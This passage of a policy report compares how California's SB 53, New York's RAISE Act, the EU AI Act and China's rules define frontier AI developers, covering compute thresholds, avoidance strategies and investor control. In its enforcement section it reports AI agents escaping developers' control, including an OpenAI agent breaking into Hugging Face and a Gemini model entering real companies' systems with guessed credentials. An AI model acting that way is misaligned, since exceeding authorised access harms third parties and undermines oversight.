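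Google's entry would therefore show that Alphabet owns it, which is already well known. Anthropic's could be more informative while the company is private, because it would name any investor with at least 5 per cent, potentially including Amazon and Google. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, New York's register will no longer list minority investors, so it will not show the links between a specialist developer and the platforms that finance it. Federal securities law, however, generally requires public companies to disclose large shareholders.

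Large developers must also pay for the office that oversees them, in "pro rata shares". The statute doesn't define the basis for these shares. If officials used total revenue, Amazon would pay far more than Anthropic because of its retail sales. If they used AI revenue, they would have to measure it, which is difficult.

A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus whatever it owed towards the office's costs. Publicity might give a large company a stronger reason to comply, since the state will publish a list of registered developers.

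### Applying the tests to the four companies

Nvidia has the lowest revenue of the four integrated platforms, and it averages more than $500 million a day. Microsoft's Xbox revenue alone is more than forty times what the revenue test requires. All four companies will pass that test every year for the foreseeable future, so only the training test can determine whether they are large frontier developers.

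Google almost certainly meets the training test. It doesn't publish how much computing it used to train Gemini. But Gemini competes with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the largest models had begun to pass 10^26 operations by mid-2025. Amazon is harder to judge because it has said little about how much computing went into Nova.

Microsoft may have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations only recently. In August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, a language model trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, those chips would have to run continuously for about 193 days to reach the threshold, which is longer than most training runs. The newer MAI-Base-2 is more likely to have reached it, although Microsoft's low-cost approach to training could keep the company near the threshold for longer than its size would suggest.

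Nvidia's published figures allow a direct estimate. Engineers approximate a language model's training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, released in 2024, on 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

That is less than a fifth of the threshold. Unless Nvidia has since trained something much larger, it isn't a frontier developer at all.

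All four companies have published safety frameworks broadly like those SB 53 requires. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia followed in 2025, before SB 53 became law. The companies were carrying out voluntary commitments that grew out of an international summit in Seoul, so the frameworks don't show that any of the four accepts that the state laws cover it. Anthropic, by contrast, published a framework in December 2025 specifically to comply with SB 53. California keeps no register of frontier developers, so New York's list should be the first official record of which platforms consider themselves covered.

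Selling access to another company's model doesn't make a company a frontier developer under New York law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes developers from companies that only use, license, host or build on others' models, and the statutory definition mentions only training. A cloud company that offered Claude but trained no models would have no duties under the law.

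A cloud company that also trains its own frontier model is in a different position. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or when "deploying a new frontier model", and the duty isn't limited to models the developer trained. Deploying means making a model available to a third party. If training Nova takes more than 10^26 operations, a literal reading would require Amazon to publish a report each time it added another company's new frontier model to Bedrock. A court would probably read the duty more narrowly, since the model's developer has to publish the same facts. The problem arises only for companies that both train models and resell other companies' models, as Microsoft, Google and Amazon do.

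New York's penalty for failing to register has a similar flaw. It applies to "any person" who deploys a "large frontier model" without a current registration (New York State Senate, 2026), but the law defines "large frontier developer" and not "large frontier model." This is most likely a drafting slip, because the duty to register falls only on large developers.

The revenue test is more of a problem for laboratories with little or no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If a laboratory like this trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't need a safety framework. If only its own staff used the model, it wouldn't have to publish a release report either. It would still have to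 report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk.

A laboratory with rapidly growing sales can fall outside the definition for a while, because the test uses sales from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had no sales in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

Seven months after New York dropped its spending test, legislators proposed a new one that would close this gap. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill, introduced at the end of October, would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models, even if they had no public products.

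### What training compute leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and eight months, so a later model could match a covered one without being covered itself.

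The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided an early example. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding when it was released in January 2025.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several much smaller models, one of which beat o1-mini on a number of tests. SB 53 counts the computing that a developer applies to a model, but it doesn't mention the computing that went into a larger model whose answers the smaller one learned from. New York's original rule on distillation, which the March amendments removed, would have missed this best-known case of distillation because R1 was below the threshold and the distillation almost certainly cost far less than $5 million.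 The rule might have caught more expensive cases later.

The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. Anyone can make an existing model more capable by running it for longer, without adding to the computing used to train it.

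California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". They accepted this gap in the law's coverage because they also wanted to avoid burdening small companies.

A fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027, and 200 or more are expected to do so by 2030.

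The revenue test will exempt some of the small companies that train these models, but not large companies in other industries. Suppose that by 2030 a supermarket chain can train a model of this size for a few million dollars and uses it to answer customers' questions. The chain would count as a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, even if its model was years behind the best. A specialist laboratory with a much more dangerous model would not count as one if its revenue was $400 million.

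SB 53 tries to deal with this through an annual review by California's Department of Technology. The department must recommend definitions that apply to models at the frontier, to developers "who are themselves at the frontier" and, for the stricter duties, to developers with ample resources. But it can only recommend, and the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold. New York's office will publish its own recommendations from 2028. If the two states revise their thresholds at different times, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not the other.

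### Ways to stay outside the definition

The most obvious way to avoid the training test is to stop just short of its threshold. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations would be a tenth below the threshold. If efficiency improves at the rate Epoch AI estimated, it would make up the difference in about five weeks. A developer that wanted to use 10^27 operations would have to give up nine-tenths of that computing, and would need more than two years to make it up.

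The leading developers are unlikely to stay below the threshold, because they would fall too far behind. Staying below it is easier for a company content to follow a few months behind them, as Microsoft has said it is, or for one that gives models away to sell chips, as Nvidia does. For now these companies would gain little by avoiding coverage, since SB 53 mostly requires documents of a kind they already publish. Audits in Illinois will make coverage more expensive. The new bill in New York would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid coverage, because it would let the state limit the computing that covered developers use for training.

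A company could also start from another developer's model. Microsoft, for example, has rights to use OpenAI's models and other technology until 2032 under an agreement announced in October 2025. Suppose it took an OpenAI model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and adapted it with 10^24 more. The result would arguably still be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But this would not make Microsoft a frontier developer, because the definition requires a developer to have used the threshold amount of computing itself. OpenAI would have duties for the model it trained, but it might know little about Microsoft's changes. SB 1047 had a rule for expensive fine-tuning, but 10^24 operations would have been far too few to trigger it.

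A corporate group might try to split one training run among its subsidiaries so that none used 10^26 operations. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no similar rule for their computing. The New York and Illinois laws guard against this better, because both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A California court might well treat the subsidiaries as one developer anyway, especially if the same engineers ran the whole project.

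If Amazon, as a contractor, ran a training job on its own machines following another company's instructions, SB 53 does not specify which of them would be the person who "trained" the model. The customer is the more natural answer, since it makes the decisions and keeps the model.

### Defining a frontier model by what it can do

A law could avoid most of these problems by defining a frontier model by its abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" this way, covering models that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

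A definition like this fits the purpose of a safety law better. It would cover a dangerous model even if it was efficient or distilled, and leave out the supermarket's chatbot however much computing went into it. It would also treat the integrated platforms more consistently. If Microsoft matched the leading models within a few months, its models would be covered soon after theirs, whatever it had spent on training.

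The main difficulty is timing, because before training a developer can calculate how many operations it plans to use but can only guess what the model will be able to do. Tests after training help, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability if the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little time. Users may also make the model more capable later by connecting it to tools. A company could discover that it had been breaking the law for months, or release a model in good faith and come under the law when somebody else found a better way to use it.

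Companies would also have a reason not to test their models thoroughly if their own tests determined whether the law applied to them. Independent testing would reduce this problem, but the state would first need some simpler measure to decide whose models to test.

Biden's order defined the models it covered by capability, but companies had to know whether to report to the government, so the order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The lower threshold covered specialised models that the state laws now leave out, because those laws apply only to foundation models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before officials had replaced the temporary figures.

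In 2026, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061) and a June executive order on voluntary review of models revived the idea in Washington. Uncertainty about whether a model qualifies is much easier to tolerate in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can ask for a review without admitting to a breach, than in one where a mistake leads to a fine or a ban on release.

The state laws already combine the two approaches to some extent. Compute determines which companies are covered, and each large developer must then explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company therefore knows it is covered before it has to make the uncertain judgement about capabilities. Each company also chooses its own capability thresholds, and a developer whose efficient model stays below 10^26 operations never has to set any.

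A better combination would use a much lower compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, to decide who must test their models, and keep the stricter duties for models that independent testers find dangerous. More companies would have to run tests, including some with harmless models. But the threshold would have covered Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, as well as a model from a laboratory with no revenue. It would still have missed DeepSeek's R1, which suggests that even this threshold would need regular revision.

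## Defining a company by the models it places on the market

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, whereas the American state laws divide companies into frontier developers and everyone else. A company's role under the Act can differ from one model to the next. Amazon, for example, is the "provider" of its Nova models but not of Anthropic's Claude, although it sells access to both.

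### What makes a company a provider

The Act regulates both AI models and AI systems, which include finished products such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The definition of a provider includes having a model developed, so it covers a company that pays a contractor to build one. If a bank commissioned a model and sold it under the bank's name, the bank, not the contractor, would be the provider. California's SB 53 is unclear about such cases.

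"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Microsoft could reduce its AI revenue by including an assistant in its office software at no extra charge, but it would still be placing the model on the market. The AI Act applies to providers based anywhere in the world if they place models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

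The reference to a company's own name separates developers from shops that resell their models. But a company that licensed another developer's finished model and sold it under a new brand would have neither developed the model nor commissioned it, so on a literal reading it wouldn't be the provider. The Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, if it puts its name on the system, but it has no such rule for models.

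### What counts as a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can become part of many different products. This is close to the American definition of a foundation model. A company can't measure "significant generality" before deciding whether to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much computation. At the chip speed and price used earlier for the 10^26 threshold, this would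 cost about $139,000, so a fairly small company can be a provider.

Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who compared legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, note that the guidelines exclude models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music, even if they exceed the threshold. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. They add that the Commission never explained what "competently" means.

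The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it can revise them much more easily than legislators can amend the Act.

Every provider must document how it built the model, give other companies the information they need to build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

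### When several companies work on one model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes a provider only if adapting the model takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Microsoft could use up to a third of that, about 1.7 × 10^26, to change the model without becoming the provider of the new version. If Microsoft couldn't know or estimate OpenAI's figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is one-fiftieth of the first limit, so a modifier has good reason to ask its supplier for the actual figure.

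artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these substitute figures as if they always applied, which would turn many more modifiers into providers. It also explains what happens to a company that does cross the line. Its duties usually cover only its own changes and the data it added, but if the original model has systemic risk, it must meet all the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

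The one-third rule is sensible for a small company that trains a model on the vocabulary of insurance law. It is less reassuring for the largest models, because hardly anyone has access to a third of the compute used to train them. A company could remove such a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that amount without becoming a provider.

The original developer can't use the rule to avoid its duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer's later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power that training uses. Google therefore remains the provider of a Gemini model when it updates the model.

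When several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider under the guidelines, though the collaboration itself can be the provider instead. Partners could take this into account when choosing a coordinator.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer also remains responsible when another company builds its model into a product for Europeans, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. In that case, the guidelines treat the company that brings the model into the EU as the model's provider, though that company might know very little about how the developer trained it.

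### The presumption of systemic risk

A model has "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training passes 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions as before. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

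A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or doesn't pose systemic risks for some other reason. The duties end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a provider can't delay them by making a weak argument.

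This helps when unexceptional models pass a fixed threshold, a problem that the American laws leave to future legislators. A supermarket chain could escape the extra duties by showing that its chatbot was years behind the leading models, whereas in California it would have to wait for a new law.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It could have designated DeepSeek's R1, for example, if it had judged the model as capable as the most advanced ones. Lenhart and Adams warn that the threshold may encourage developers to keep models just below it without making them safer, but the Commission's power to designate makes that strategy less reliable.

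### Applying the definition to the four companies

*Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a company's own model as placed on the market when the company builds it into a product it supplies to others. Google therefore has duties for Gemini as a model when it builds Gemini into Search, even though it isn't offering Gemini there as a separate product. It also has duties for Search as a system that contains the model. These duties don't depend on whether Search is an AI business, the question that makes Senator Sanders's bill so hard to apply to Google.

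Models that stay inside a company are harder to classify. The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that Google used to choose which advertisements to show, because the model would be essential to a service. It also wouldn't cover a model that screened job applicants in Dublin, because the screening would affect their rights.

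A model that helped Google's engineers write software for Search would be a borderline case, since they could write the same software more slowly without it. A model that only helped researchers design its successor would probably be exempt. That exemption is a serious gap in a safety law, and a revenue test has the same gap.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude to customers in the EU, but Anthropic is the provider under the EU AI Act because it developed Claude and supplies it under its own name. The Act's "distributor" role covers only companies that make AI systems, rather than models, available. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's model therefore seems to have no duties for that model.

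Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and is their provider under the Act. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork and from appointing a representative, but only if they publish the parameters and don't charge for the model. Nvidia's chip sales probably don't count as charging for the models, since people can download them without buying a chip.

Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, from 2024, is above the threshold, so it is presumed to be one of them, though Nvidia could reasonably argue that a model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced. Nvidia has until August 2027 to comply for models it placed on the EU market before August 2025.

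The results can differ a good deal from those under California's law:

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Google uses a model above 10^26 operations only for internal research | Probably no provider | Google has duties, including reports on risks from internal use |
| Amazon hosts Claude | Anthropic is the provider | Anthropic has duties; Amazon might too if it has trained a frontier model |
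| Nvidia releases the 2024 Nemotron | Nvidia is the provider, with presumed systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| A start-up sells a model trained with 10^24 operations | The start-up is the provider | Below the threshold |

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Nvidia isn't on the list, and Meta refused to sign.

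A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them. The list of signatories is still informative, because signing makes sense only for a company that provides general-purpose models or expects to. Three of the four integrated platforms have signed and so have in effect accepted the role of model provider, without anyone having to decide whether they are AI companies.

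### One regulator for the model and the product

A company that supplies both a model and a product built on it has duties for both, and originally it could have had several regulators. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The Act's original wording, reproduced in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*, also let the AI Office supervise a system if "the same provider" had developed both it and the model.

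The effect of that wording depended on how a company organised its subsidiaries. If one Google subsidiary developed Gemini and another developed the product, they were arguably different providers, in which case the AI Office would have had no power over the product.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The AI Office is now the only regulator for a system if the same provider, or providers within "the same undertaking", developed both the system and the model. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent and the subsidiaries it controls. A group can therefore no longer change its regulator by moving the model to a different subsidiary.

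The AI Office also became the regulator for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. This category comes from another EU law and includes Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Amazon's shop. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, some AI in banking, and systems that courts or police use.

Under the new rule, the AI Office supervises Microsoft 365 Copilot when it uses an MAI model, because Microsoft developed both the model and the product, but national authorities supervise it when it uses an Anthropic model. The rule doesn't specify who supervises a product that switches between the two. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a simpler case because it belongs to a very large platform whichever company's model it uses.

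The Omnibus postponed many rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. But it didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models and restrict or recall them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets its testers ask for the same access as a provider's own employees, including to source code and model weights (the parameters that training produced). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

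The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked companies with systemic-risk models extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so the European category of provider is much broader.

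Models that escaped their developers' control were the first serious test of the definition. In July an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

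Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If a model escaped during testing, before anyone had offered it in the EU, its developer could argue that it wasn't legally a general-purpose AI model. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such models. Lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

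The Commission can reasonably reply that at least one duty begins during development, because a company must give notice as soon as it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be long before release. The guidelines also treat later training as part of the same model's life, which would help if the escaped model was a new version of one already on sale. Neither argument works well for an entirely new model that its developer never meant to release. California's law avoids this problem by covering a company from the start of training.

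By 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Fines on worldwide turnover

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act regulates Amazon only for particular models, but the fine could depend on everything Amazon sells. Amazon could therefore be fined far more than Anthropic for the same breach, mainly because of its shops. Three per cent of Amazon's 2025 sales is about $21.5 billion, while 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

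The article on these fines refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning parent companies. If only the provider's own turnover counted, Amazon could reduce the maximum fine to €15 million by making a subsidiary with almost no revenue the provider of Nova. The Commission would very likely argue that the whole group's turnover counts, as it does in competition cases, but a company could use the wording to dispute this.

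### China's definition

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, also define the role of provider. They apply to any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide text, images, sound, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface.

A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model counts as a provider under China's rules, even if it has never trained a model. In the EU, it would be the provider of the chatbot as a system, but not of the model. The Chinese rules have no compute threshold because they are largely about what the public sees. They make the provider responsible for the content, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government.

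The rules expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption for internal use is wider than the EU's. A Chinese bank could use a model to help decide who gets a loan without falling under the rules, as long as it didn't offer the model's output to the public. The EU's exemption wouldn't cover a European bank that used its own model this way, because the use would affect people's rights. Nvidia probably wouldn't be providing a content service under the Chinese rules if it only published a model's parameters for download, but a company that used them to run a chatbot would be.

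### How companies could avoid the role

A company that places a model on the market is still its provider if it calls the model "analytics software", bundles it with other products or merges with a company in another industry. A definition based on this role is harder to avoid than one based on AI revenue, and it lets the same rules apply to a specialist developer and an integrated platform.

A company can still choose not to offer a model in the EU. In 2024 Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 image-reading models to people and companies based in the EU. Google or Microsoft would lose a large market if they did the same with their main models, but they might delay releasing a new model there while they prepared the documents.

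A developer could also keep its strongest model private and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The developer would be the provider of the smaller model, but might argue that the stronger one was only a research tool. To prevent this, the EU could apply the systemic-risk duties to any model above the threshold once a company began using it for real work, even if the company didn't offer it to customers.

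A role definition is less useful for a tax or a public stake in AI. Google and a start-up with a $139,000 model are both providers, so a legislature would still have to decide how much each owed. Like SB 53's definition, the European one would miss companies that profit from AI without supplying models.

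## Defining a company by the models it owns or controls

Amazon runs Claude in its data centres, sells it to cloud customers and owns about a seventh of its developer, Anthropic. But Anthropic has the main legal duties for the model in both California and the EU. A legislature that also wanted to cover a developer's backers could define an AI company by the models it owns or controls. The legislature would then have to decide which ties count as ownership or control, because a company can be tied to a model in at least five ways.

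### Five ties to a model

A company can own a model's weights, have trained the model, hold a licence to use it, host it on its own machines, or own shares in its developer. Google and its parent, Alphabet, have every tie to Gemini except a licence, which Google doesn't need. For most other leading models, different companies hold the ties:

| Model | Owns the weights | Trained it | Holds a licence to use or resell it | Hosts it | Owns shares in the developer |
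|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Google | Not needed | Google | Alphabet |
| OpenAI's GPT models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft and others | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and others |
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google and others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Nvidia | Anyone | Anyone | Nvidia's own shareholders |

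A model's weights are a computer file, so several companies can hold identical copies. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since no human author chose the numbers. Developers mostly rely on secrecy and contracts, so in practice the owner is whoever can decide who else gets a copy.

A licence can give a company much of what an owner has. Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft has rights to the weights of OpenAI's models and to the code for running and adapting them. A law that applied only to the owner of the weights would not cover Microsoft in this case. Extending the law to everyone with a copy would bring in any student who had downloaded Nemotron.

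### When the law treats two companies as one

The simplest way to link two companies is majority ownership. Senator Sanders's bill uses it to decide which companies' receipts to add together. Other laws use the power to appoint most of the directors, since a shareholder with a small stake may have that right by contract.

Broader tests are based on actual control. California's corporations code generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, directly or indirectly. American securities rules define it similarly but add that this power can come from a contract, so someone who owns no shares could control a company.

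British merger law recognises three levels of control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, sets them out in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The highest is a controlling interest, normally a majority of votes. Below it is "de facto control", the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is "material influence", which can come from votes, a seat on the board, a loan or a supply contract that the company depends on.

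Under American accounting standards, a company generally consolidates another, adding the other's revenue and debts to its own, if it holds most of the votes. It must also do so if it directs the activities that matter most to the other's results and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. An investor with between a fifth and half of the votes normally uses the equity method, reporting its share of the other company's profit or loss but none of its revenue.

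These tests give different answers for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors and has no right to profits either. The founders' company would control Anthropic under a test based on votes, while the trust would control it under a test based on board appointments. Nobody would control it under a test based on owning half of the economic interest, because no investor owns that much.

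### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI in mid-2026, according to a summary of Microsoft's annual report by the Polish technology site CentrumXP. By then it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. According to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, Microsoft accounts for the stake under the equity method, which means it considers itself an influential investor but not a parent company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent, but it alone appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*).

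Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has come mostly from contracts. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and he was back in charge four days after his dismissal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then investigated whether the contracts gave Microsoft control of OpenAI.

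The CMA found a good deal of evidence that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had supplied all its computing power for years, and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the CMA did not say in its published decision that Microsoft blocked it. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its position.

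There was also evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI's board gave it less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's executives also played an important part in his return, as did its staff, most of whom threatened to resign. OpenAI later raised money from other investors and agreed a deal with Apple. In January 2025 it gained the right to obtain some of its computing power from sources other than Microsoft.

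The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. During the investigation, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. An AI law that linked companies through material influence would therefore have treated Microsoft and OpenAI as connected, but one that required de facto control would not.

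The decision depended on whether Microsoft's control had increased, because the time limit for reviewing the influence it gained in 2019 had passed. British merger law gives the regulator four months from when a completed merger takes place or becomes public. A law defining AI companies wouldn't need such a deadline, because it could classify companies by the models they control now.

Microsoft's influence has probably weakened since the decision. According to CentrumXP, a change to the agreement in April 2026 let OpenAI use Amazon's cloud. In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI has still committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. A company's status under a control test could therefore change with each new contract, even if its share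 ownership stayed the same.

### The investors in Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All of these shares are non-voting, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

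Amazon also holds debt that it can convert into Anthropic shares, but only while its stake is no more than 12 per cent. It could have waived this cap for the share sale but chose not to. If it converted all the debt, it would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic. A law with a 20 per cent ownership threshold would therefore have to specify whether to count shares that an investor could acquire later.

Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares as part of the sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offer price, that is just under 1 per cent of the company. Nvidia also joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* put Microsoft's gain on the Anthropic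 stake at $3.2 billion in one quarter.

The main tests give these results for the three largest corporate stakes:

| Test | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the shares | No | No | No |
| Right to appoint most directors | No | No | No |
| Power to direct management | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Material influence, as the CMA saw it | Yes (2025) | Not decided (2024) | No (2024) |
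| At least 10 per cent of the shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the 10 per cent test in the table links all three investors to the developers. But a threshold that low would make it hard to exclude ordinary investment funds. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold more than 5 per cent of most big American companies, so a 5 per cent test would count them as AI companies too.

In 2024 the CMA reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and decided not to investigate either further. In September it cleared Amazon's because Anthropic's turnover in Britain was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant British market was below a quarter. It therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November it decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

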